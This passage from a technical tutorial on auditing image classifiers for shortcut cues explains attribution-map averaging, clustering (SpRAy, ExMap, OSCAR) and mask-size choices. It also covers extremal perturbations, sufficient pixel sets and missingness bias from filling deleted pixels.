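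2. Compute a map for each image in the first set, using the same method, score and image size throughout. Add up the scores of the three colour channels at each pixel.
3. Decide what to do with negative scores.
4. Normalise each map so that its scores add up to 1.
5. Average the maps pixel by pixel.
6. Select the highest-scoring pixels until they fill the chosen area.

If $a_j(i)$ is the score of pixel $i$ in image $j$, and the investigator keeps only positive scores, the class map over $n$ images is

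$$m(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\max(0, a_j(i))}{\sum_k \max(0, a_j(k))}$$

Keeping only positive scores finds cues that support the class but misses those that count against it, such as surgical ink on a harmless mole. A second map made from the negative scores would catch these. Absolute values catch both kinds but don't distinguish between them. Summing signed scores is the riskiest choice, because opposite signs can cancel within a single object. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive scores at the edges of lesions and negative scores in their interiors.

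Normalisation stops a few images from dominating the combined map. Without it, an image whose scores total 50 counts ten times as much as one whose scores total 5. But normalisation also gives a weak map, which may be mostly noise, as much weight as a strong one.

Alternatively, the investigator can rank the pixels or regions within each image. Ranks depend only on the order of the scores, so one extreme value cannot dominate, but they discard the size of the differences between scores. The investigator must then choose whether to combine the ranks across images using the mean or the median. The median hides any cue that appears in fewer than half of the images, however strong it is.

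### Fixed and moving tags

A pixel-by-pixel average works only if the cue appears in roughly the same place in every picture. Suppose an investigator divides each picture into a 7×7 grid. In every tagged picture, the tag fills one edge cell and receives 20% of the total score. The other 80% falls on the horse and, averaged over many pictures, spreads evenly across the central 25 cells. In untagged pictures, the whole score falls in those central cells.

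| Position of the tag | Average score where the tag appears | Average score of each central cell |
|---|---|---|
| Same corner in every picture | 20% | 3.2% |
| Anywhere among the 24 edge cells, equally often | 0.83% | 3.2% |
| Same corner, but in only one picture in five | 4% | 3.84% |
| One picture in five, divided equally between two corners | 2% | 3.84% |

When the tag stays in one corner, its cell scores more than six times as high as any other, so even a very small mask would remove it. When the tag moves around the edge, its score falls below the horse's. The mask then deletes part of the horse and leaves the tag in every picture, even though the classifier relies on the tag just as much.

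The last two rows resemble the real horse pictures, about a fifth of which had a source tag. When the tag is always in the same corner, it barely ranks first in the average, and a little noise could reverse the order. When the tag appears in two positions, the horse ranks first. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate the same loss with ships. A network may recognise one ship by its sails and another by its bow or wheelhouse, but the average map shows only the centre of the image.

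Gu and Shi's planted cue would have been easy to find with a class map. They pasted a 4×4 magenta square into the top left corner of 32×32 images after any random cropping and flipping, so it was always in the same place. They suggest testing random placement in future work.

The simplest way to handle a cue whose position varies between images is a per-image mask, which deletes the highest-scoring area of each picture separately. In the example, the mask covers the tag wherever it lies, provided that no cell of the horse scores above 20% in that picture. The investigator can crop out the deleted areas and view them side by side, which makes a recurring tag easy to see. However, single maps are noisier than averages, and per-image masks will often delete the object itself because they select whatever the classifier used most in each picture.

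### Clustering the maps

Another reply is to group similar maps before averaging them. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, for this purpose. It runs as follows:

1. Compute an LRP map for each image of a class.
2. Measure how similar the maps are and link each one to its most similar neighbours.
3. Use the pattern of links to estimate how many groups there are, and assign each map to a group.
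4. Look at pictures and maps from each group to see what the classifier used.

Step 3 uses the graph Laplacian matrix, $L = D - W$. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between maps $i$ and $j$, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the sum of each row of $W$. $L$ has one zero eigenvalue for each group of maps that has no links to the other groups. For example, four maps might include two focused on a tag and two on a horse, with a link of strength 1 inside each pair and none between the pairs. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups. Real groups have weak links between them, so the smallest eigenvalues are close to zero, and the investigator looks for a large gap after them.

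For the horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used wooden hurdles and other features of riding scenes. In the other two, it used the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. Averaging over all the horse pictures would have blended these groups. The tag stays in a consistent place when each group has its own deletion map.

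The method also found a shortcut that manual inspection had missed. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked at maps from all 20 classes of a deep network without noticing anything wrong with "aeroplane". Clustering revealed a group of aeroplane pictures in which the network used the padding at the image borders. This padding, added to make the pictures square, was mostly plain blue around aeroplanes. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirms that the cue mattered.

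Someone still has to inspect the groups, and a benchmark like ImageNet has 1,000 classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) scores how clearly the maps of each class separate into clusters, so an investigator can start with the most suspicious classes. A class with a high score does not necessarily have a shortcut, since a classifier may also have several legitimate ways to recognise an object.

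SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it works better for a tag that usually appears in one of two places than for one that can appear anywhere. A tag that can appear in any of 24 edge cells could produce 24 small groups or none that stand out. Clustering also needs pictures with and without the cue. If every picture of a class has the tag in the same corner, all the maps may form one group, but the class average will show the tag clearly. It therefore makes sense to look at both the clusters and the class average.

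Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions, with little data and a shortcut that almost always matched the label. They used it to sort images by whether the shortcut was present, and found that it performed poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance between the groups. This is a serious limitation for audits, because networks are most likely to learn a shortcut when it nearly always matches the label. Even so, they knew of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the images by hand.

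### ExMap: retraining with clustered maps

In *ExMap*, Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer used clustered maps to repair classifiers. They computed LRP maps for validation images, clustered the maps from all classes together, and combined each image's cluster with its class label to form a provisional group. They then retrained the network's last layer on data balanced across these groups. Each group is meant to represent a combination such as "water bird on land", although nobody has labelled the backgrounds.

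They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the true group that the classifier handles worst. The Waterbirds benchmark pairs birds with land or water backgrounds. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, blond hair is correlated with being female. UrbanCars shows cars with a typical background and a typical object beside them, but in the version in the table, only the background serves as a shortcut.

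| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.8% | 41.1% | 55.6% |
| Retrained with clusters of internal features | 91.7% | 83.3% | 69.1% |
| Retrained with clusters of LRP maps (ExMap) | 92.5% | 84.4% | 71.4% |
| Retrained with true group labels | 92.1% | 86.9% | 77.5% |

Clustering the network's internal features instead of its LRP maps gives most of the same improvement, so the maps add only one or two points. The maps made a larger difference when UrbanCars had both shortcuts. The original network's accuracy fell by 69.0 points when both the background and the nearby object were unusual for the car. Retraining with feature clusters reduced this drop to 63.4 points, and ExMap reduced it to 30.7.

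For an audit, these results are indirect evidence that clustered maps contain information about shortcuts, because worst-group accuracy measures the retrained network, and retraining can succeed even if the clusters match the true groups only roughly. On Waterbirds, the simpler k-means algorithm gave almost the same accuracy as spectral clustering. An investigator could inspect each of ExMap's clusters and build a deletion map for it, as with SpRAy's.

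### OSCAR: comparing the maps of three models

An influential region may hold legitimate evidence, and neither averaging nor clustering addresses that problem. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, approach it by comparing models. Their method, OSCAR, starts with an attribute that may be linked to the label, such as a patient's sex. It uses three models:

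- The audited model predicts the label and may have learned a shortcut.
- The reference model predicts the same label, but its training data are balanced so that the attribute says little or nothing about the label.
- The attribute model uses the balanced images to predict the attribute itself.

If the audited model uses regions that reveal a person's sex, its maps should resemble those of the attribute model. Some resemblance may be innocent, because both models may look at the same part of the body for different reasons. OSCAR uses the reference model to allow for this. The procedure is:

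1. Compute an attribution map from each model for every test image.
2. Divide the images into regions, such as the squares of a grid, and average the scores within each region.
3. Rank the regions within each image, with 1 for the most important.
4. Take each region's median rank over all images. This gives one list of ranks, or profile, per model.
5. Calculate the partial correlation between the profiles of the audited model and the attribute model, controlling for the reference model.
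6. Map how much each region contributes to that correlation.

To control for the reference model, OSCAR fits a straight line that predicts the audited model's profile from the reference model's profile, and does the same for the attribute model. It then correlates the errors of the two predictions. An equivalent formula uses the ordinary correlations $r$ between the profiles of the audited model ($T$), the attribute model ($A$) and the reference model ($B$):

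$$\rho_{TA \cdot B} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}}$$

Suppose $r_{TA}$ is 0.6. If both models correlate with the reference model at 0.8, the partial correlation is −0.11, so the reference model accounts for the whole resemblance. If both of those correlations are only 0.2, the partial correlation is 0.58, and most of the resemblance remains unexplained.

For the map in step 6, let $z_T(r)$ and $z_A(r)$ be the two prediction errors for region $r$, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The region's contribution is $z_T(r)\,z_A(r)$. It is large and positive where the audited and attribute models both rank the region much higher than expected from the reference model, or both rank it much lower. A region can therefore be bright on this map even if the audited model doesn't use it heavily, so the investigator should check its rank.

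Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on three datasets, using maps that came mainly from Grad-CAM. In CelebA, the label was blond hair and the attribute was gender. The label was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in ADNI, a set of three-dimensional brain scans. The attribute in both was sex. They made the link between label and attribute very strong. For example, the audited CelebA model trained on 4,975 blond women and 4,975 non-blond men, but only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women.

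| Images | Network | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet50 | 0.96 to 0.97 |
| CelebA | InceptionV3 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| CheXpert | ResNet50 | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| CheXpert | InceptionV3 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| ADNI | 3D ResNet50 | 0.89 |

The ranges cover different ways of dividing the images. High values alone would prove little because the measure might be high for any model, so Achara and colleagues gradually weakened the shortcut. They raised the share of training images that broke the link from 0.5% to 40%. The partial correlation fell towards zero on CheXpert and became negative on CelebA. On CheXpert, the ordinary correlation between the audited and attribute models hardly changed, so the comparison with the reference model was needed to detect the weakening.

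They also tested whether the audited network's internal features could predict the attribute. For the CelebA ResNet50, the features predicted gender with an AUROC of 0.982 with the strongest shortcut and 0.972 after balanced training, even though the balanced network had much higher worst-group accuracy. The fact that a network encodes an attribute is therefore weak evidence that it uses the attribute. OSCAR's measure tracked the shortcut better.

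The strongest evidence for the maps themselves comes from an experiment in which Achara and colleagues used them to reweight positions in the network's last feature maps, reducing the influence of regions linked to the attribute and increasing that of regions linked to the task. This raised worst-group accuracy for the CelebA ResNet50 from 20.8% to 74.8%. Maps with their values moved to the wrong places gave an average of 21.1%, so the location mattered. InceptionV3 improved less, from 17.2% to 38.0%. On CheXpert, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and fell slightly for the other. Achara and colleagues suggest that this is partly because effusions appear in different places, and the signs of sex in a chest X-ray may also be spread widely.

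OSCAR's significance test probably gives p-values that are too small. It shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often a shuffle produces a correlation as strong as the observed one. This treats the regions as interchangeable, but neighbouring regions on a smooth Grad-CAM map tend to have similar scores, so there are fewer independent regions than the test assumes. The fall in correlation as the shortcut weakened is more convincing.

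OSCAR also has the same limits as a class average. The images must line up, as cropped faces and chest X-rays roughly do, so a tag that moves from picture to picture could disappear from the ranks. Because OSCAR uses the median, it can miss cues that appear in only a minority of images. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts confined to part of a dataset need further work.

The larger restriction for an unknown cue is that OSCAR needs a candidate attribute, with a label for each image used to train the attribute model. The investigator must already suspect what the cue is correlated with, but doesn't need to know where it is or what it looks like. An engineer checking an arthritis network could use the hospital recorded for each X-ray as the attribute, and might then find a hospital tag in the corner. She could repeat the analysis for the scanner, the patient's age and any other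 recorded attribute. If the cue is unrelated to every recorded attribute, OSCAR gives her nothing to compare, and she has to go back to deletion maps and clusters made from the audited model alone.

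## Choosing how much of the image to delete

An attribution map ranks pixels but doesn't determine how many to delete. This choice directly affects Δ, because deleting more of an image usually does more damage, whatever the deleted area contains. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) points out that the informative deletions are therefore small ones with a large effect.

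Suppose an investigator compares two classifiers by deleting every pixel that scores above half of the map's maximum. This rule removes 3% of the image for one classifier and 15% for the other. If Δ is larger for the second, the larger mask may be the reason. A budgeted mask avoids this problem because the investigator fixes its area in advance. Gu and Shi suggest deleting 2 to 5% of the pixels, but give no reason for that range. They also recommend reporting the mask's area and construction with the result.

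### The 2 to 5% budget

| Image size | Total pixels | 2% budget | 5% budget | Width of a square with that area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 1,024 | 20 pixels | 51 pixels | 4.5 to 7 pixels |
| 224×224 | 50,176 | 1,004 pixels | 2,509 pixels | 32 to 50 pixels |

Gu and Shi's planted square covers 16 pixels of a 32×32 image, or 1.6%. If the attribution map ranks those pixels highest, deleting the top 2% of pixels removes the whole square and 4 other pixels. Deleting the top 5% removes the square and 35 other pixels, so more than two thirds of the deleted pixels are outside the square.

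A budget that is too small leaves part of the cue visible, so Δ is too low. One that is too large also removes legitimate evidence, so Δ is too high. Suppose the square fills 1.6% of the image, and covering all of it lowers a classifier's accuracy by 10 points, while covering only part of it has no effect. Suppose also that deleting each further 1% of the image lowers accuracy by another 2 points. The correct Δ is 10 points, but the measured Δ is 0 at a budget of 1%, 10.8 points at 2%, 16.8 at 5% and 26.8 at 10%.

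Real effects can be small. When Gu and Shi blacked out exactly the 16 pixels of their square, the accuracy of a network trained from scratch fell from 62.8% to 60.8%. The effect of deleting 35 extra pixels could easily hide a difference of 2 percentage points.

When the cue is unknown, the investigator can't tell whether a budget is too small or too large. A 40×40-pixel tag fills 3.2% of a 224×224 image, so a 2% budget would leave more than a third of it in place. It is therefore safer to choose several budgets beforehand, such as 1, 2, 5 and 10%, and report Δ for all of them alongside Δ for random masks of equal area. Choosing the budget with the largest Δ afterwards would exaggerate the classifier's reliance on the cue.

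### Taking the top pixels from a map

The simplest way to choose pixels within a deletion budget is to sort an existing map and delete the highest-scoring ones. This takes no further runs of the classifier, but deleting those pixels together does not always lower the classifier's score the most. Suppose a classifier adds 2 points to its score only if it detects both A and B, and 1.5 points if it detects C. In a sweep that deletes one region at a time, A and B each score 2 and C scores 1.5. With a budget of two regions, sorting selects A and B, which lowers the score by 2, whereas deleting A and C would lower it by 3.5.

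### Penalising the area

An investigator can instead search for the whole mask at once. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel $u$ a mask value $m(u)$ between 1 (keep) and 0 (delete). If $\Phi(x; m)$ is the image after deletion and $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$, they look for

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \Big[\lambda \sum_u \big(1 - m(u)\big) + f_c\big(\Phi(x; m)\big)\Big]$$

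The first term penalizes deletion, so deleting one more pixel is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by more than $\lambda$. Fong and Vedaldi find the mask with 300 steps of gradient descent per image, and they usually blur the deleted pixels.

Without further restrictions, the search exploits quirks of the network. The mask for a photograph of a cup had fine swirls along the rim, and the mask for a photograph of a pole added sharp artificial shapes to the sky but did not alter the pole. Both masks lowered the score without showing what the network normally uses. To make such masks less likely, Fong and Vedaldi optimised a coarse 28×28 mask and enlarged it, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, and shifted the image by a few pixels at random during the search.

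The restricted masks revealed at least one plausible shortcut. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon, although a jar full of sauce was also visible. Blurring the spoon by hand lowered the label's probability more than blurring the jar did. Fong and Vedaldi then looked through some of ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures, which seemed to show more spoons than jars.

For an audit, the method has two drawbacks. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each deleted pixel, so the total deleted area differs between images and between classifiers. Fong and Vedaldi also noticed that the masks failed to mark very small objects, which they attribute to the area and smoothness penalties. The masks could miss a small hospital tag for the same reason.

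### Fixing the area during the search

Fong and colleagues make the area a condition of the search. In their notation, $m(u) = 1$ marks a selected pixel, and $m \otimes x$ is the image with everything outside the selection blurred. For an area fraction $a$ of an image with $N$ pixels, they look for

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \; f_c(m \otimes x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_u m(u) = aN$$

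where $f_c$ is now the logit and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks. This version finds the region that best supports the class when the network sees nothing else clearly. To find the most damaging deletion, the investigator minimises $f_c((1-m) \otimes x)$ instead.

Gradient descent needs mask values that can vary continuously, and a limit on their sum alone would allow a faint mask over the whole image. Fong and colleagues therefore sort the mask's values from lowest to highest and compare them with a target list $r_a$, which consists of $(1-a)N$ zeros followed by $aN$ ones:

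$$R_a(m) = \lVert \text{sort}(m) - r_a \rVert^2$$

For five pixels and an area of 40%, the target is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0 has a penalty of 0.10. A mask with 0.4 everywhere has the same sum but a penalty of 1.2. Selecting any two pixels fully gives a penalty of zero, so the penalty fixes the area without influencing which pixels the search selects. Fong and colleagues give the penalty a very large weight, so the final mask meets the target almost exactly.

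In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) also guard against faint masks by pushing mask values towards a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1. However, they train the mask generator together with the classifier, so the masks describe that new classifier and cannot be used to audit an existing one.

Smoothness needs care too, because ordinary blurring lowers a mask's peaks and leaves few pixels fully selected. Fong and colleagues place a soft-edged disc, $k$, around each point of a coarse mask $\bar{m}$ and take the highest value at each pixel:

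$$m(u) = \max_v \; k(u - v)\,\bar{m}(v)$$

A point with the value 1 keeps that value, and the mask can't change faster across the image than the disc does. In practice, a softened maximum replaces the exact one so that gradients reach more points during optimization.

The extremal perturbation method repeats its search at areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image. The extremal perturbation is the result for the smallest area that reaches a chosen score, by default the whole image's score. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole image did. Deleting about 20% lowered the score as much as blurring the whole image.

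If gradient descent found the best mask at each area tested, no mask from the same smooth family with a smaller tested area could reach the chosen score. The search also takes much more computation than integrated gradients. At 1,600 steps per mask, testing six areas on 1,000 images takes 9.6 million steps, compared with 50,000 for integrated gradients.

In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) reduce the mask to a single closed curve around a movable centre. A short sum of waves sets the curve's radius in each direction, so a curve with $K$ waves needs only $2K + 3$ parameters. To fix the area, they penalise the difference between the fraction of the image enclosed and a target. They drew contours at targets from 10 to 70% and compared them with randomly placed circles.

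A contour is easier to inspect than a free mask because it cannot break up into scattered pixels. But a single contour can cover tags in two corners only by also covering the space between them, and Karimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the method handles elongated objects poorly. Their smallest target is also twice Gu and Shi's maximum budget. Their search compares the network's internal features before and after masking, so the contour may enclose something that affects those features but is irrelevant to the class being audited.

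### Deleting a region or keeping only that region

Deleting a region tests whether it is necessary for the classifier's prediction, and keeping only that region tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a tag fills 1% of an image and a horse fills 30%.

| What the classifier requires | Smallest region that is enough | Smallest deletion that changes the prediction |
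|---|---|---|
| Either the tag or the horse | Tag (1%) | Tag and horse (31%) |
| Both the tag and the horse | Tag and horse (31%) | Tag (1%) |

In the first case, deleting 2% of the image has no effect, although the tag alone would produce the prediction. In the second, the same deletion reveals the tag, but no 2% region is enough to produce the prediction by itself. Since Δ measures the effect of deletion, an investigator should optimise the mask for deletion. They can then test the region alone to find cues that deletion misses because another cue also produces the prediction.

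*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that masks optimised for deletion generally cover fewer pixels than masks optimised for preservation, because removing part of the evidence is usually enough to destroy it. The second row of the table shows an extreme case.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows that predictions from a sufficient region can be unstable. For one photograph, a small set of pixels was enough for a ResNet-50 to predict "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changed the prediction to a young newt, although the network classified the whole photograph as a ladybug. A sufficient region can also produce the same prediction as the full image with much lower confidence. In another photograph,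 a set of pixels that made "washbasin" the top class gave it a probability of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full picture.

In the ladybug case, showing the network more of the photograph made its prediction worse. Fong and colleagues found that the score rose steadily with the area shown for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, but they compared only smooth, optimised masks at widely spaced areas. The score can change much less regularly with arbitrary sets of pixels.

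### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues compared maps using a deletion curve, which plots the class probability as more of the top-ranked pixels are removed and so shows the result for every amount of deletion. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area under the curve. *REVEX* (2024) notes that summarising either curve by its area avoids having to choose a threshold.

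For an audit, this summary can hide the most important part of the curve. The table shows the class probability for two imaginary classifiers.

| Pixels deleted | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Deleting the first 2% of the pixels removes two thirds of classifier A's probability and almost none of classifier B's. The areas under the two curves are the same because A's probability then stays level while B's keeps falling. An investigator looking for a small cue should therefore read the left end of the curve.

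A steep early drop means that a small deletion has a large effect. The deleted area may contain a tag, but it may also contain a dog's face, or the deletion itself may have disrupted the network's prediction. A flat start may mean that the classifier uses evidence spread over the whole image, that the map ranks the pixels badly, or that a second cue still supports the prediction after the first is deleted. To turn the curve into an estimate of Δ, the investigator can plot accuracy over many images instead of the probability for one.

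### Tiny sets of pixels that are enough

A small region can influence a classifier without containing anything a person could name. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for minimal sets of pixels that keep a network's confidence above a threshold. They start with the full image and repeatedly mask the pixel whose removal reduces confidence least, until no pixels remain. The pixels masked last form the set.

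They applied this to CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32 pictures in ten classes, and kept 5% of each image, or 51 pixels. This is the upper end of Gu and Shi's budget. The table gives the test accuracy of three networks trained on full images.

| Network | Full images | Best 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
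| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the chosen pixels than about the full pictures. Four people who saw 100 of these sparse images classified 19.2% correctly. Their accuracy was 40.0% with 30% of the pixels kept and 68.2% with half kept. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to a person.

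For ImageNet, the exhaustive search would take about 4 billion runs per image, so a faster search used gradients to remove 100 pixels at a time. An Inception v3 network scored 77.2% on full images, 73.9% on the 10% of pixels this search kept, and 0.75% on a random 10%. Many of the kept pixels lay outside the object. For "pizza" they traced the plate and table, for "giant panda" they included bamboo, and for "traffic light" they were in the sky. ResNet50 depended less on so few pixels. Its score fell from 76.1% on full images to 45.1% on the kept 10%.

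### Dataset patterns and search artefacts

Carter and colleagues argue that the pixel sets contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. As evidence, they trained new networks on only the best 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 image. The networks reached 92.5 to 95.0% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way.

One of their results suggests a different explanation for part of this success. A ResNet20 reached 92.5% accuracy when trained on full images, but 94.9% when trained and tested on only the 5% of pixels chosen with ResNet18, which is almost exactly ResNet18's own accuracy. A smaller network is unlikely to do better with less of each image unless the choice of pixels itself carries information. ResNet18's prediction guided that choice, so the pattern of surviving pixels may partly reveal that prediction.

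The networks trained on random pixels avoid this problem, because no classifier influenced which pixels were kept. They reached 50 to 54% accuracy with 5% of the pixels, about five times the rate of guessing. Scattered pixels therefore carry class information across the dataset, though less than the best sets seem to show. A classifier that uses such a pattern depends on something real in the data, but a person who cropped out the mask and looked at it would not find a tag or any other object.

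The location of a set of pixels can also be an artefact of the search. ResNet20's pixels clustered along the bottom border of CIFAR-10 images, which looked like a border shortcut, but the cluster moved towards the centre when Carter and colleagues broke ties between equally unimportant pixels at random. The gradient-based search produced sets near the edges for the same benchmark. Carter and colleagues interpreted a similar concentration near the borders of ImageNet images as reliance on the background, but they found it with the gradient-based search too, so it may be partly an artefact.

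An investigator who finds a mask with no visible content can repeat the search with a different tie-breaking rule or algorithm. If the mask moves, its location is poor evidence of a cue. Testing the same pixels on a second network is less conclusive because the two networks may have learned different patterns. One ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of its own 5% pixel subsets, but another ResNet18 trained on the same data correctly classified only 25.8% of them.

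### Several sufficient sets in one image

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 images and confirmed that the smallest sufficient region depends heavily on the network. The search splits an image into four parts, tests which combinations keep the original top class, and divides the successful parts further. The search repeats this from different random divisions to rank the pixels, then adds them in order until the original class returns.

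The average set ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNext network to 25% for an Inception network. The sets for the best networks of the five architectures also differed in location, with overlap scores between 0.14 and 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets. A fixed limit of 5% could therefore cover everything one network needs for a prediction but only a fifth of what another needs.

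The size of a set does not reliably indicate a wrong prediction either. Kelly and colleagues found that sets for misclassified images were larger by 2.6% of the image area, while Carter and colleagues found they were smaller. The two studies used different networks and defined "sufficient" differently. Carter and colleagues required a fixed confidence, while Kelly and colleagues required only the same top class.

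Using square patches, Shitole and colleagues found that a single image can contain several sets of regions that are each enough on their own to support the classification. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) extends their search to superpixels.

Carter and colleagues' algorithm can look for such backups. After finding one sufficient set of pixels, it masks them and searches the rest of the image, repeating until the remaining pixels can no longer reach the confidence threshold. If it finds four sets that each cover 3% of the image, deleting 5% of the image can remove only one set completely, so a Δ near zero would be weak evidence that the classifier ignores that set.

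## Choosing what replaces the deleted pixels

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so an investigator has to fill deleted pixels with something. The classifier's output therefore depends on the fill as well as on the loss of the original content. Every choice of fill also involves an assumption about what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and the same holds for Δ.

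### Missingness bias

A classifier trained only on intact photographs has not been trained to ignore black squares. Missingness bias is a systematic change in its predictions caused by the unnatural look of deleted areas rather than the loss of their content. The change is systematic because the wrong predictions are concentrated in a few classes.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class before and after random deletions. If $q_c$ is the share of clean images that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $q'_c$ is the share after deletion, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

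$$D = \sum_c q'_c \ln \frac{q'_c}{q_c}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 50 of 100 clean brain scans "tumour" and 50 "healthy". After random patches turn black, it labels 20 "tumour" and 80 "healthy". Then

$$D = 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} = -0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193$$

If the shares stay at 50 and 50, $D$ is zero.

Because $D$ compares only totals, it misses changes that cancel out. If deletion turns 25 "tumour" predictions into "healthy" and 25 "healthy" predictions into "tumour", half the answers have changed but $D$ is still zero. $D$ can also rise when the classifier's answers are reasonable, such as "healthy" when a mask covers the tumour. It is easiest to interpret when the masks avoid the evidence for the class.

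### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) compared two ImageNet classifiers of similar size, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-S. ViT-S cuts the image into 16×16-pixel patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. The later layers of a transformer accept any number of tokens, so an investigator can drop the tokens of the deleted patches instead of filling in their pixels.

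Jain and colleagues removed patches step by step from 10,000 validation images, each divided into 196 patches. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S. They used three removal orders: random, most salient first, and least salient first.

When half of each image was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph covered in a grid of black squares looks something like a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the mask. ViT-S's predictions were still spread almost evenly over the classes.

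ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, which makes loss of evidence an unlikely explanation. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of ResNet-50's changed predictions were unrelated to the picture. When ViT-S changed its prediction, the new class was usually related to the old one.

Part of this difference comes from the architecture rather than from dropping tokens. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for both models, ViT-S showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2023) cites earlier findings that vision transformers keep up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the image blacked out.

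The bias can also make the maps unreliable. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked patches from different colours agreed hardly more than random rankings would. They then deleted the top-ranked patches and counted changed predictions. ResNet-50's predictions changed at about the same rate whether the ranking came from its own map, a second ResNet-50, ViT-S or chance. In an audit, this would make a good deletion mask look no better than a random one. ViT-S's predictions changed most when the ranking came from its own map, as they should.

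An audit that deletes 2 to 5% of the image removes only 4 to 10 of the 196 patches, far fewer than these experiments did. Sridhar and colleagues report that the bias depends strongly on the share of the image deleted. Jain and colleagues also found less bias with very large patches, which suggests that one compact mask disturbs a network less than scattered squares covering the same area. Small, compact masks are therefore less likely to bias the results, though neither study shows that the remaining bias is negligible.

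Dropping tokens requires a transformer and access to its internals, and it deletes whole patches. A 20-pixel tag touches between 4 and 9 patches, depending on its position, so removing it deletes 2.0 to 4.6% of a 224-pixel image, although the tag fills only 0.8%. Balasubramanian writes that dropping tokens makes a transformer completely insensitive to the fill colour and to the mask's shape. This is correct for colour but too strong for shape, because the remaining tokens keep their positions, which still show where the gaps are.

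### Correcting the outputs

Transformers can also show the bias when the fill is black. Sridhar and colleagues trained one to detect tumours in brain scans. On one scan it correctly predicted "tumour" but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour in view. Over many scans, deletion pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when the masks spared the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

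Their remedy leaves the classifier alone and adjusts its outputs. If $z$ is the list of logits for a masked image, the corrected logits are

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a list of constants. They choose both so that the corrected prediction for each masked image matches the classifier's own prediction for the clean image, as far as possible:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{CrossEntropy}\big(W f(x') + b,\; \text{Class}(f(x))\big)\big]$$

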